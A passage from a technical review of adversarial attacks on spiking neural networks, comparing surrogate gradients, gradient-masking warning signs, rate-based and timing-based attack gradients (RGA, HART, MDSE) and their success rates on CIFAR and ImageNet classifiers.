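Xu and colleagues measured how much the choice of surrogate gradient can change the outcome of an attack. They attacked undefended spiking networks, keeping the real spikes in the forward pass and changing only the surrogate in the backward pass. They tested seven surrogates using APGD at five budgets from 0.0062 to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each test used 1,000 correctly classified images, or 2,000 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

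The networks included a directly trained VGG-16, a converted VGG-16, and a spiking residual network called SEW ResNet-18. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The CIFAR-10 columns use the largest budget. The last column uses the smallest because attacks with nearly every surrogate succeed on ImageNet at the largest budget.

| Surrogate in the attack | Direct VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Converted VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | SEW ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SEW ResNet-18, ImageNet (0.0062) |
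|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.6 | 94.1 | 92.3 | 79.7 |
| Gaussian | 90.6 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 69.9 |
| Triangular | 89.9 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 72.5 |
| Sigmoid | 78.8 | 41.7 | 64.3 | 61.2 |
| Rectangular | 75.1 | 90.2 | 85.1 | 43.8 |
| Piecewise exponential | 19.6 | 21.8 | 85.9 | 81.2 |
| Fast sigmoid | 17.4 | 83.5 | 83.0 | 67.4 |

On the directly trained VGG-16, the attack succeeded 94.6% of the time with the arctangent gradient and 17.4% of the time with the fast sigmoid. (The paper's text gives the arctangent figure as 64.6%, but this is a misprint. The table has 94.6%, and the same attack had already reached 91.3% at the next smaller budget.) The network classified 89.2% of clean images correctly, so its robust accuracy is about 5% when measured with the arctangent and about 74% with the fast sigmoid.

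An accuracy of 74% would be remarkable, since the most robust CIFAR-10 model that Athalye and colleagues tested at this budget, an ordinary network with adversarial training, kept 47%. Anyone who attacked the spiking network with the fast sigmoid alone could have reported that it beat this defence by a wide margin without any special training.

The best surrogate gradient depended on the network. The piecewise exponential was one of the two worst on both VGG-16 networks but the best on ImageNet. The fast sigmoid failed against the directly trained VGG-16 but succeeded 83.5% of the time against the converted one. The arctangent came first or close to it in all four columns, and Xu and colleagues used it for most of their later tests, but they learned this only by running the comparison.

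The experiments don't show why the fast sigmoid does so badly on one network. In the form that the paper prints, it is 0.5 at the threshold, 0.31 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.2 at a distance of 1. This makes it much flatter than the arctangent, which suggests mismatch, but the ordinary sigmoid is even flatter over that range and reached 78.8%. The cause may instead lie further from the threshold. At a distance of 5, the fast sigmoid is about four times as large as the ordinary sigmoid, so neurons that are nowhere near firing keep adding to the gradient. The directly trained VGG-16 also ran for 20 time steps, compared with 5 or 10 for the converted ones, which would give errors more time to build up.

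Training works with many surrogate gradient shapes, so a researcher who has trained an accurate network with one shape has little reason to doubt that shape and may well use it for the attack too.

### The warning signs

An evaluator who had only the fast sigmoid would need a way to notice that the attack had failed. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of a masked gradient, each a result that could not occur if the attack were working properly. They caution that the list may not cover every case.

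A one-step attack should never beat a many-step attack, since the many-step attack can do everything the other can. If it does, the longer search has probably got stuck. Lun and colleagues recorded this when they attacked a spiking transformer for ImageNet with a method that computes gradients from firing rates. At a budget of 2/255, the one-step version succeeded on 0.47% of images and the many-step version on 0.03%. With the surrogate from the network's own training, the two versions succeeded on 47.52% and 90.01%. The network was almost defenceless, but it would have looked almost perfectly robust from the first pair of numbers alone. A milder form of the symptom appeared in the 2019 experiments by Sharmin and colleagues, where going from two steps to seven made little difference.

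A black-box attack should not beat a white-box attack, because the white-box attacker has all the same information and more. Xu and colleagues found a case where one did when they tested whether adversarial images transfer between networks. The strongest of four white-box attacks fooled a converted VGG-16 with 10 time steps on 57.6% of images, while adversarial images made on an ordinary VGG-16 fooled it on 98.6%. The white-box attacks in this test were probably weaker than they should have been, since a separate APGD test with the same arctangent surrogate had succeeded 94.1% of the time on a converted VGG-16. This check is easy to run on converted networks, because each one shares its weights with the ordinary network it was converted from.

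In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) attacked one of their networks with a white-box attack using several surrogate gradients, then with Square Attack, a black-box method that only queries the network's outputs. At 8/255, the network kept 21.1% accuracy under the white-box attack and 36.3% under Square Attack with 5,000 queries. The white-box attack was stronger, so this test shows no sign of gradient masking.

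The third symptom is an attack that fails even with an unlimited budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A deterministic network gives that grey picture a single label, so it can be right on at most 10% of a test set with ten equally common classes. An attack at this budget that leaves more than 10% robust accuracy has missed adversarial examples that must exist. In tests by El-Allami and colleagues, a spiking LeNet-5 kept about 91% accuracy at a budget of 1, which is an extreme case of this symptom if its pixel values ran from 0 to 1. Checking for this symptom takes very little computation and doesn't require any knowledge of surrogates.

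Random search can also expose a failed attack. The evaluator tries 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If any fool the network where the gradient attack did not, the gradient is probably poor, because random changes are normally a very weak attack. In the ten-pixel example, changes of 8/255 with random signs shift the neuron's input by about 0.05, compared with 0.16 if every sign is right, and the gap widens as the number of pixels grows. Random search suits spiking networks because it needs no derivative, but each point requires a full run over all the time steps.

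Finally, an attack should succeed more often with a larger budget. On CIFAR-100, the fast sigmoid attack on the directly trained VGG-16 succeeded on 17.8% of images at the smallest budget, 16.6% at an intermediate budget, and 19.7% at five times the smallest. The arctangent attack's success rate rose from 61.8% to 99.0% over the same range.

On CIFAR-10, however, the same faulty attack passes this test. Its success rate rises smoothly across the five budgets (4.4%, 5.1%, 7.9%, 13.1% and 17.4%), as it would on a network that really was hard to fool. Readers who saw only this curve could not tell that another surrogate succeeds more than five times as often. An attack can therefore fail without showing any of the symptoms that would reveal the failure.

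### Trying many surrogates and keeping the best

If nobody can tell in advance which surrogate will work, the simplest answer is to try many. Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, turned this into an evaluation method. Earlier studies had usually attacked with the surrogate used in training, and they called such evaluations naive. Their ensemble runs each attack separately with 16 surrogate settings:

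- a triangular function with five widths from 0.25 to 3;
- a rectangular function with five widths from 0.25 to 4;
- an exponential function with six combinations of height and steepness.

It adds three other ways of handling spikes in the backward pass. The first ignores the spike and passes the error straight through, the second uses firing rates, and the third treats each neuron as a rectified linear unit.

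An image counts as robust only if it survives all 19 versions. This is stricter than reporting the best single surrogate, because different surrogates may succeed on different images. If two attacks each fool the network on 60% of images, together they may fool it on anywhere from 60% (if they succeed on the same images) to 100%. If their successes are independent, the figure is 84%.

The clearest test used a published network that Ding and colleagues had trained with SNN-RAT, a robust training method. They originally evaluated it with seven steps of PGD at 8/255, using the training surrogate, and reported robust accuracy of 21.16% on CIFAR-10 and 11.31% on CIFAR-100. Özdenizci and Legenstein reproduced these figures, then ran the same seven-step attack as an ensemble and got 13.47% and 7.76%. About a third of the reported robustness depended on the attacker using only the training surrogate.

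Schmolli and colleagues, a group that includes Özdenizci and Legenstein, compared such an ensemble with the firing-rate attack of Bu and colleagues. On a network for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the ten-step rate attack left 16.4% robust accuracy at 4/255 and the ten-step ensemble left 8.9%. On a version with 90% of its connections removed, even a one-step ensemble was slightly stronger than the ten-step rate attack, leaving 14.7% robust accuracy against 15.7%. Some advantage is expected because the ensemble has many attempts at each image and the rate attack has one, but only the strongest result matters for judging a defence.

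The method takes more computation. With 19 versions, a seven-step attack needs 133 gradient calculations per image, each of which runs backwards through every layer and time step. The method is also limited to the surrogates on its list, and each version uses the same surrogate at every step.

### Choosing a surrogate at every step

The mixed dynamic spiking estimation attack (MDSE) of Xu and colleagues removes the second of these limits. At every step, it computes the gradient with each surrogate in its set, takes a trial step along each, and runs the network forward on the resulting images. It keeps the surrogate whose trial step produced the highest loss:

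u(i) = argmax over u in U of L(x(i) + A(u))

where U is the set of surrogates, x(i) is the image at step i, and A(u) is the change that the attack would make with surrogate u. The forward run uses the real spikes, so the attack checks each approximate direction against what the network actually does. This goes some way to repairing the weakness from the first section, that a step along a surrogate gradient may not increase the error at all. The rule is greedy, however. It takes the best step now, which need not lead to the best image after 40 steps, and it still takes a step if every candidate lowers the loss.

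The "mixed" half of the attack has another purpose, which is to fool two or more networks at once, including ordinary ones. Images made to fool a spiking network often leave a network of a different design unaffected, so a defender who runs one of each might seem safe. MDSE adds up the gradients of all the networks:

G = Σ α_s·φ_s + Σ α_v·β_v·∇L_v

The first sum runs over the spiking networks, with φ_s the gradient from the best surrogate. The second runs over the other networks, with an extra factor β_v that accounts for attention in transformers and is 1 for the rest. The coefficients α weight the networks. They differ from pixel to pixel, and the attack adjusts them at every step to lower the score of the correct class relative to the highest-scoring other class. This adjustment requires differentiating the sign function in the attack's own update. The sign function is another step function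 without a useful derivative, so Xu and colleagues again use a smooth substitute.

In these tests, an attack succeeds only if both networks in a pair give a wrong answer. For a vision transformer paired with a spiking ResNet on CIFAR-10, MDSE succeeded on 96.8% of images. The best attack that used only one network's gradient reached 12.5%, and an earlier method that mixes gradients with fixed, equal weights reached 23.9%.

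The gap between MDSE and the single-network attacks is not very informative, since those attacks had no information about the other network. A fairer comparison is with a momentum attack that has the same access as MDSE, randomly transforms the input and combines the gradients of both networks. On an ordinary VGG-16 paired with a spiking ResNet, with 40 steps on CIFAR-10, this attack reached 86.6%, about four points below MDSE's 90.4%.

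Xu and colleagues tested how much of this comes from switching surrogates by comparing MDSE with a version that used one fixed surrogate, on pairs of spiking networks with adversarial training. Using several surrogates raised the attack success rate by 2.1 to 24.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 6.4 points on CIFAR-100. The two largest gains, 24.5 and 17.1 points, both came from pairs that included a HIRE-SNN, and most of the others were below 7 points. Adding more surrogates did not always help. On one pair, the rate rose from 23.2% with one surrogate to 28.4% with four, fell to 27.6% with five, and reached 29.7% with seven.

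### A surrogate fitted to the network

An attacker who tries a list of surrogate shapes may not have the right one on the list. The attacker also cannot always look up the surrogate used in training. A finished network needs only its structure and weights to run, so a published model may come without any record of the surrogate. Lun and colleagues call this the problem of invisible surrogate gradients, and to get around it they derive a surrogate from the network's behaviour.

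They start by asking what a small random change would do to a neuron's output. Take the potential u, add and subtract a random amount z·δ, and see whether the spike changes:

G = z·(h(u + zδ − θ) − h(u − zδ − θ)) / (2δ)

Here h is the step function that turns potential into spikes, and θ is the threshold. If the random amount is too small to push the potential across the threshold, the two terms are equal and G is 0. If it is large enough, G is |z|/(2δ). The average of G over many random values of z estimates how sensitive the neuron is to changes of that size.

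Two choices turn this average into a formula. Lun and colleagues draw z from a standard normal distribution, and they set δ to σ, the standard deviation of the membrane potential, which the attacker can measure by running the network. The average is then

g(u) = 1/(σ·√(2π)) · exp(−(u − θ)² / (2σ²))

This surrogate gradient is a bell curve centred on the threshold, and its width σ matches the spread of the potentials, so it is wide when they are scattered and narrow when they are bunched together. The trade-off between vanishing gradients and gradient mismatch therefore no longer depends on a guessed width. For a neuron 0.5 from its threshold, the surrogate gradient is 0.48 when σ is 0.5 and 0.09 when σ is 0.2.

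Most neurons do not fire at most time steps, so far more potentials lie below the threshold than above it, and neurons below it dominate the gradient. To correct for this, Lun and colleagues move the peak of the curve above the threshold by half of σ. With σ = 0.5, a neuron 0.25 above the threshold counts about 1.65 times as much as one 0.25 below. In their tests, attacks became stronger as the shift increased from zero, then weaker when it grew too large.

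The derivation is less rigorous than it looks. It assumes that potentials follow a normal distribution and that an attack does not change that distribution much. The second assumption is justified on the grounds that a large change in firing rates would show up in power consumption and reveal the attack. That gives an attacker a reason to keep firing rates stable, but it doesn't show that they stay stable. The formula is also approximately correct only for neurons whose potential is near the average, while the neurons that matter are near the threshold, as the paper acknowledges. The main evidence for the formula is how well the attack works.

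The advantage is largest in one-step attacks. The next table shows FGSM success rates (%) at 8/255 against the spiking ResNet18s on CIFAR-10. Each row is a network trained with a different surrogate, and each column is a surrogate used by the attacker.

| Trained with | Rectangle, width 0.5 | Rectangle, width 1 | Rectangle, width 2 | Arctangent | Triangle | Potential-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
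| Rectangle, width 0.5 | 29.25 | 44.50 | 50.73 | 65.35 | 38.41 | 79.85 |
| Rectangle, width 1 | 27.20 | 52.36 | 64.13 | 68.56 | 41.29 | 79.56 |
| Rectangle, width 2 | 20.99 | 48.33 | 73.03 | 59.41 | 37.06 | 84.68 |
| Arctangent | 25.72 | 47.10 | 60.98 | 66.91 | 37.79 | 82.07 |
| Triangle | 26.34 | 44.90 | 55.69 | 68.09 | 36.31 | 79.77 |

The training surrogate was the best of the five fixed choices on only two of the five networks. On the network trained with a triangle surrogate, it was the second worst, with a one-step attack success rate of 36.31% compared with 68.09% for the arctangent. An evaluation that uses only the training surrogate can therefore miss nearly half of the one-step successes that another standard surrogate would find. The potential-dependent surrogate had the highest success rate on every network.

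With many steps, the potential-dependent surrogate has a less consistent advantage. At 8/255, PGD with the training surrogate already succeeded on 99.81% of images against the ResNet18, which left almost no room for improvement. At 2/255, the potential-dependent surrogate did slightly better than the training surrogate on that network (69.62% against 66.74%) but slightly worse on VGG11 (39.20% against 41.07%), on CIFAR-100 (78.50% against 81.92%) and on the ImageNet transformer (87.43% against 90.01%). HART, an earlier attack that combines firing rates with timing, beat both on those three. A surrogate that adapts to the network is a good default, but comparison with other surrogates is still necessary.

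The choice mattered much more on a ResNet18 that Lun and colleagues had trained on adversarial images with a budget of 2/255. PGD at 8/255 succeeded 28.23% of the time with the training surrogate and 62.16% with the potential-dependent one. These rates must exclude images that the network already misclassified, because the lowest rate measured on this network, 4.10%, is below its 9.35% error rate on clean images. Its robust accuracy was therefore about 65% when attacked with the training surrogate and 34% with the potential-dependent one.

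## What happens when the attacker works with firing rates?

The surrogate attacks described so far send the error backwards through every time step, so mistakes in the approximation build up across steps as well as layers. An attacker could leave time out of the calculation if a network responded only to how many spikes its neurons fire, not when. Bu and colleagues tested whether trained VGG-11 networks behave this way by randomly shuffling each neuron's output spikes across the time steps, so that a neuron that had fired at steps 1, 2 and 5 might fire at 3, 4 and 8 instead. A network that relied on timing would lose much of its accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the shuffled figures averaged over ten runs.

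| Dataset | Training | Time steps | λ | Reset | Normal | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Conversion | 16 | 1.0 | Soft | 93.25 | 93.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | STBP | 8 | 1.0 | Soft | 92.75 | 92.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | STBP | 8 | 1.0 | Hard | 93.06 | 92.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | STBP | 8 | 0.9 | Hard | 93.03 | 92.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | STBP | 8 | 0.5 | Hard | 91.48 | 91.23 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | STBP | 10 | 0.9 | Hard | 77.00 | 75.40 |

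No network lost more than 0.85 points on CIFAR-10, and the converted one gained slightly. The loss was 1.6 points on CIFAR10-DVS, a version of the dataset recorded with an event camera, which registers changes in brightness over time. Bu and colleagues concluded that these networks carry most of their information in firing rates. This is expected for the CIFAR-10 networks, since direct encoding presents the same picture at every step and gives them little timing information to learn from. Yu, Liu and colleagues use this reliance on firing rates to reduce the computing resources that training needs, by replacing detailed derivatives over time with averages.

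A random shuffle shows only what happens on average, so the small loss on CIFAR10-DVS doesn't rule out that a few well-chosen shifts could do much more damage. Similarly, random noise rarely fools an image classifier, while a chosen perturbation of the same size does. *Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who moves the spikes of an event recording in time without changing their number.

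### A gradient without time

The Rate Gradient Approximation attack (RGA) of Bu and colleagues runs the network forward with its real spikes. In the backward calculation, it describes each neuron by two averages over the run. One is the firing rate r, and the other is the average input I, which for neuron i is

I_i = Σ_j w_ij·r_j + b_i

This step involves no approximation, since averaging the weighted spikes over time is the same as weighting the average spikes. The error then passes from the neurons i of one layer to a neuron j in the layer below by the ordinary chain rule:

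∂L/∂r_j = Σ_i ∂L/∂r_i · ∂r_i/∂I_i · w_ij

The attacker repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels. Each layer needs one calculation instead of one per time step, and no error passes from one time step to an earlier one. The attacker can read every factor off the network except ∂r/∂I, the response of a neuron's firing rate to its average input.

Bu and colleagues start from a neuron's response to a constant input. Without leak, the firing rate rises in proportion to the input and stops at 1, as in conversion, so its slope is 1/θ for inputs between 0 and θ and 0 elsewhere. But inputs in a real network fluctuate, and this slope would have been wrongly set to 0 for many of the neurons that Bu and colleagues sampled from a trained VGG-11. For example, a neuron with a threshold of 1 and a hard reset that receives an input of 4 at every third step and nothing in between has an average input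 of 1.33, which is above the threshold. But it fires only a third of the time, so its rate could still rise. RGA therefore assumes that the rate reaches 1 at βθ instead of θ, with β = 2. The slope becomes 1/(βθ) for average inputs from 0 to βθ and 0 elsewhere.

If all neurons have the same threshold, this slope is the same for every neuron that passes a gradient, and a constant factor doesn't affect the signs that FGSM and PGD use. Against a network without leak, RGA therefore amounts to attacking an ordinary network of rectified linear units that switch off above 2θ, except that which units are on depends on the real spiking run.

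### The curve of a leaky neuron

With leak, the response is harder to use. Apart from rounding up to whole steps, it follows the formula that Sharmin and colleagues used when they argued that leak makes a neuron fire less often:

r = 1 / ⌈log_λ(1 − θ·(1 − λ)/I)⌉

where log_λ is the logarithm to base λ and the brackets round up to a whole step. For the worked neuron, with λ = 0.5 and θ = 1, an input of 0.60 gives 2.58, which rounds up to 3 and means a rate of 1/3. An input of 0.55 gives 3.46, or a spike every fourth step.

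Rounding turns the curve into a staircase, which is flat except at its jumps. Without rounding, the slope is still zero for inputs below (1 − λ)θ, where the neuron never fires, and above θ, where it fires at every step. The slope also grows without bound as the input falls toward the lower limit. In the worked example, that limit is 0.5, and the slope is 1.8 at an input of 0.6, 4.4 at 0.51 and 17.9 at 0.501. Multiplying these slopes over many layers makes the gradient vanish on some paths and explode on others.

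Bu and colleagues replace the curve with two straight lines that meet at (1 − λ)θ:

∂r/∂I = k, if 0 ≤ I ≤ (1 − λ)θ

∂r/∂I = (1 − k·θ·(1 − λ)) / ((β + λ − 1)·θ), if (1 − λ)θ < I ≤ βθ

∂r/∂I = 0, otherwise

They set the lower slope k to 0.2 and β again to 2. For the example neuron, the slope is then 0.2 up to an input of 0.5 and 0.6 from there to an input of 2. At λ = 1 the first line disappears and the second has slope 1/(βθ), as for a neuron without leak. The lower line needs some slope because a fluctuating input can make the neuron fire even when its average is low. A constant input of 1/3 never makes the example neuron fire, but an input of 1 at every third step, which has the same average, makes it fire each time.

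The two lines also keep the gradients along different paths through the network on a similar scale. At λ = 0.5 the larger slope is three times the smaller, so over five layers, ignoring the weights, two paths with nonzero gradients can differ by a factor of at most 243. In the earlier example, the arctangent surrogate with α = 10 produced a factor of about 1.9 million. However, RGA gives the same slope to a neuron about to fire and one far from firing, as long as their average inputs fall within the same range.

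### Borrowing extra time steps

A firing rate measured over 8 steps can only be a multiple of 1/8, so it is a coarse estimate of how strongly a neuron responds. The time-extended version of RGA runs the network for two or three times as many steps while it creates the adversarial image, then tests the image on the network with its normal number of steps. The longer run takes more computation, and the gradient it produces belongs to a slightly different network from the one being attacked.

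Against a directly encoded VGG-11 without leak, doubling the steps raised the success rate of FGSM with RGA from 93.7% to 94.7%. It barely changed the rate for FGSM with STBP gradients (86.3% to 86.1%), and it lowered the rate for STBP images that Bu and colleagues transferred from a separately trained network (68.0% to 64.8%). An STBP gradient passes back through all the extra steps, while RGA only averages over them. RGA's gain is modest because direct encoding leaves little noise to average out, and Bu and colleagues found the method more useful against Poisson input.

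### Results at 8/255

Bu and colleagues trained all their target networks with STBP and attacked them with FGSM and with five-step PGD, using a step size of 2/255. The table shows white-box attack success rates, in per cent, for directly encoded CIFAR-10 networks with 8 time steps.

| Network | FGSM, STBP | FGSM, RGA | PGD, STBP | PGD, RGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, λ = 1.0 | 86.3 | 93.7 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
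| VGG-11, λ = 0.9 | 89.9 | 94.4 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| VGG-11, λ = 0.5 | 91.7 | 93.6 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| ResNet-17, λ = 0.9 | 84.2 | 92.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

In the first row, RGA cut the number of images that survived FGSM from 1,277 to 583. Among the VGG-11 networks, RGA's advantage in one-step attacks was largest without leak and shrank to two points at λ = 0.5. The leaky networks were no harder to attack, and one-step attacks with STBP gradients succeeded more often as the leak grew stronger.

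With five steps of PGD, the choice of gradient hardly matters. STBP left 47 images correctly classified and RGA left 16. These networks had no defence except their spikes, and five steps with an ordinary training gradient fooled them on practically every image. Hiding the weights doesn't help much either. When Bu and colleagues crafted PGD images on a separately trained copy of the VGG-11, the images still fooled the target between 86% and 94% of the time.

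Success rates so close to 100% also help in judging other results. If a paper reports that a directly encoded, undefended CIFAR-10 network withstands a multi-step attack at 8/255 on a large share of images, the most likely explanation is a bad gradient. Attacks on Poisson-encoded networks were much less successful, but the randomness of the input complicates that measurement. Rates near 100% also leave little room for differences between attacks to show. To see which gradient is better, an evaluator needs a smaller perturbation budget, a network with adversarial training, or a target whose weights the attacker does not have.

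RGA is less effective under those conditions. In later tests by some of the same researchers on the VGG-11 without leak, PGD at 2/255 succeeded on 61.4% of images with RGA and 65.6% with STBP. At λ = 0.5, the figures were 62.1% and 66.3%. RGA may do worse because a small perturbation can only flip neurons already close to their threshold, and RGA does not single these out. Wang and colleagues found that RGA falls further behind STBP in 100-step attacks on adversarially trained networks.

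### What the average leaves out

The later tests come from Hao, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Threaten Spiking Neural Networks through Combining Rate and Temporal Information*, who asked how much an attacker loses by averaging over time. For a neuron with a soft reset, a threshold of 1 and an initial potential of 0, adding up the update rule over all T steps gives

r = I − (v(T) + (1 − λ)·Σ v(t)) / T

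Here v(t) is the potential left after any spike at step t, and the sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1. The rate equals the average input minus a remainder, which comes from the potential still in the neuron at the end and the potential that leaked away during the run. With a soft reset and an input of 0.60, the example neuron holds 0.60, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.625 after its four steps. The remainder is (0.625 + 0.5 × 1.55)/4 = 0.35, so the rate is 0.25, or one spike in four steps. Without leak, the remainder shrinks as the run gets longer, which is why conversion works well with many steps, but with leak it may not shrink.

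The remainder depends on the order in which the input arrives. Hao and colleagues describe a neuron that receives +1.5 from one connection and −0.5 from another, each for three of six steps, so its average input is 0.5 whatever their order. If the two alternate, starting with the positive one, the neuron fires three times. It fires four times if all the positive inputs come first and twice if all the negative inputs come first. The firing rate is 1/2, 2/3 or 1/3 for the same average input, so no single curve can relate average input to firing rate exactly.

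They measured this effect by how much the ratio of rate to input varies among neurons with the same average input. Under the assumption that potentials follow a uniform distribution, the variation is proportional to

((T − 1)·(1 − λ)² + 1) / T²

With 8 steps, this is 0.016 for a neuron without leak and 0.043 at λ = 0.5, so more leak and shorter runs should preserve more timing information. The full formula in the paper cannot be right in general, because it contains a further factor that comes from integrating a function across a point where it is infinite. The dependence on λ and T does not rely on that factor, only on the assumption about the potentials.

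As evidence, Hao and colleagues report that an attack based only on rates worked less well on networks with more leak. FGSM with 8 steps succeeded 92.6% of the time without leak and 88.3% of the time at λ = 0.5. But the shuffling test points the other way, because hard-reset networks with more leak lost less accuracy: 0.85 points without leak, 0.49 at λ = 0.9 and 0.26 at λ = 0.5. The two findings are compatible if the order of spikes in a leaky network changes individual firing rates but doesn't often change the final answer. Timing would then affect an attacker's gradient more than it affects the network's accuracy.

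### Combining rates and timing

The attack that came out of this analysis, called HART, keeps a surrogate gradient at each time step but cuts the links between steps, which run through the retained potential and the reset. It then averages the error over time in each layer:

E = (1/T)·Σ ∂L/∂s(t)·g(t)

∂L/∂s_below(t) = Wᵀ·E

where g(t) is the surrogate at step t, W is the weight matrix and s_below stands for the spikes of the layer below. Every time step of the layer below receives the same error, so the attacker can add up the values of g(t) during the forward run and make a single backward pass, as in an ordinary network.

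The surrogate is a triangle of adjustable width γ:

g = max(γ − |u − θ|, 0) / γ²

A wide triangle gives similar weight to most neurons and makes HART resemble a pure rate attack. A narrow one favours neurons that come close to their threshold at particular steps, so the attack also depends on timing. For the worked neuron at inputs of 0.60 and 0.30 over four steps, the averages of g with γ = 1 are 0.76 and 0.46, a ratio of about 1.7. With γ = 0.5 they are 1.05 and 0.09, a ratio of 12. RGA's two slopes always give a ratio of 3 for this pair. Hao and colleagues choose γ by trying several evenly spaced values, and they found that networks without leak need a larger γ than leaky ones.

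The next table compares five attack gradients on VGG-11 networks for CIFAR-10, again as white-box success rates in per cent. The first column uses the older method of copying the spiking weights into an ordinary network. The second uses backward pass through rate (BPTR), which Ding and colleagues introduced with their SNN-RAT training method. Like RGA, BPTR differentiates the loss with respect to average firing rates. Attacks on the undefended networks used five steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. Attacks on the adversarially trained network in the last two rows used ten steps.

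| Network and attack | Ordinary copy | BPTR | STBP | RGA | HART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.0, FGSM | 71.8 | 88.8 | 86.3 | 93.7 | 96.2 |
| λ = 1.0, PGD | 67.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| λ = 0.5, FGSM | 60.4 | 82.7 | 91.7 | 93.6 | 96.3 |
| λ = 0.5, PGD | 42.1 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| λ = 0.9, adversarially trained, FGSM | 25.5 | 41.8 | 55.4 | 56.8 | 58.7 |
| λ = 0.9, adversarially trained, PGD | 20.8 | 61.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 83.5 |

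PGD did worse than FGSM on every network when both used gradients from the ordinary copy, which is a warning sign of a masked gradient. BPTR did better than STBP in a one-step attack on the network without leak but was nine points behind it at λ = 0.5. HART had the highest success rate in every row, apart from ties near 100%. On the adversarially trained network with PGD, HART's success rate was 5 points above STBP's, while RGA's was 4 points below.

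HART's biggest gains came in black-box tests, where the attacker trained a network of the same design from a different random start. At λ = 0.9, FGSM images fooled the target 85.8% of the time when made with HART, 77.3% with RGA and 73.5% with STBP. A gradient that averages over time may depend less on the exact spike pattern of the network it came from, which would help the attack transfer to another network.

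Part of HART's lead over STBP comes from tuning. When Hao and colleagues also tuned the width of the STBP surrogate, the success rate of FGSM with STBP on the network without leak rose from 86.3% to 90.4%, which closes about two fifths of the gap to HART. HART also does not lead in every test. At 2/255, PGD succeeded 12 percentage points more often with HART than with STBP on the network with λ = 0.5, but slightly less often on the network without leak (65.3% against 65.6%).

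Hao and colleagues argue that HART outperforms STBP because spiking networks keep both rate and timing information. They reason that the STBP gradient should be the most accurate for networks trained with STBP. But the training surrogate is often not the best one for an attack, as the comparison of surrogates in the previous section showed. HART also removes the links STBP uses to track timing between steps, so its success could equally mean that those links mostly add noise. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Temporal Granularity in the Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks*, object that most attacks rely on time-averaged gradients and propose one that uses the gradients at chosen time steps instead.

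### The price of an attack

Working with rates also saves computation. On a batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images, Wang and colleagues timed 100 attack steps at 7.7 seconds with BPTR, 8.0 with RGA, 11.2 with HART and 11.3 with STBP. RGA also needed about 14% less memory than STBP. HART's single backward pass should have made it faster than STBP too, but in this implementation it took about as long.

In *Timestep-Compressed Attack on Spiking Neural Networks through Timestep-Level Backpropagation*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) set out to make attacks fast enough for live video. At 30 frames per second, an attacker has about 33 milliseconds to alter each frame. Most of the PGD attacks they timed on 8-step networks took longer, even with only two iterations.

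They first removed the temporal links from the backward pass of a one-step STBP attack and found that its final success rate barely changed. That allowed them to split the run into windows of w steps and update the image after each window, without waiting for the whole run to finish:

δ_n = clip(δ_(n−1) + ε·sign(∇L_n))

Here δ_n is the perturbation after window n, L_n is the loss on that window's output, and clip keeps every pixel within the budget. The attack stops once the sum of the losses reaches a chosen limit, so it ends early on images that are easy to fool. With w = 2 and 8 time steps, it makes up to four updates during one run of the network, while FGSM makes one. These additional updates are a likely reason the method fools more images than FGSM, a result Kang and colleagues call counter-intuitive.

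Another saving comes from skipping the first few steps, when most neurons are still building up potential and few fire, so the gradient contains little information. The attack starts from stored potentials instead. For each class, Kang and colleagues optimise an artificial image in advance, run it through the network for two steps and keep the resulting potentials, limited to values between 0.2 and 0.5. Most of the benefit seems to come from the limits. In a test on VGG-11 with one-step windows and a single update, the attack succeeded on 87.8% of images with the limits and 14.8% without them. Designing a separate image for each class and making its potentials resemble real ones added only about three percentage points in the same test.

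The combined method matched the success rate of the attacks it was compared with in up to 56.6% less time in the white-box setting and up to 57.1% less in the black-box setting. Both figures are best cases, from STBP gradients on VGG-11 and CIFAR-10. On VGG-11 and CIFAR-100, the method was only comparable to the older attacks. The study tested only undefended networks at 8/255, so it shows that such networks can be broken quickly, but not that the method finds adversarial examples that slower attacks miss. Images on which the attack succeeded in the first window were often ambiguous even to a human viewer, with small objects or poor contrast, and the network had little confidence in its original answer. Clear images that the network classified with confidence took up to eight windows.

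## How much robustness survives longer attacks with adaptive gradients?

The attacks of Bu and colleagues and of Hao and colleagues ran for at most ten steps, so they don't show how much robustness a defended network would keep under a longer attack. Wang and colleagues ran 100 iterations, and in some tests 1,000, against spiking networks with adversarial training, which means training on attacked images generated during the process. They also redesigned both parts of the usual attack, the surrogate gradient and the optimiser that turns gradients into changes to the image. They published the work, with code, in June 2026 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference.

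### How much gradient a surrogate loses

A sharp surrogate passes almost nothing through neurons far from their threshold. Wang and colleagues put a number on this fault. They consider any surrogate g that is symmetric about the threshold, never rises with distance from it, and has a total area of 1. The gradient-vanishing degree at distance x is then

G(x) = ∫ g(t) dt, from t = −x to t = x

This is the share of the surrogate's area that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron does. A value near 1 means that the neuron sits far out in the tail, where it passes little gradient. The true derivative of a spike has all its area exactly at the threshold, so G is 1 at every other distance. For the arctangent surrogate,

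G(x) = (2/π)·arctan(π·α·x/2)

A neuron 0.5 from its threshold has a G of 0.64 at sharpness α = 2 and 0.92 at α = 10.

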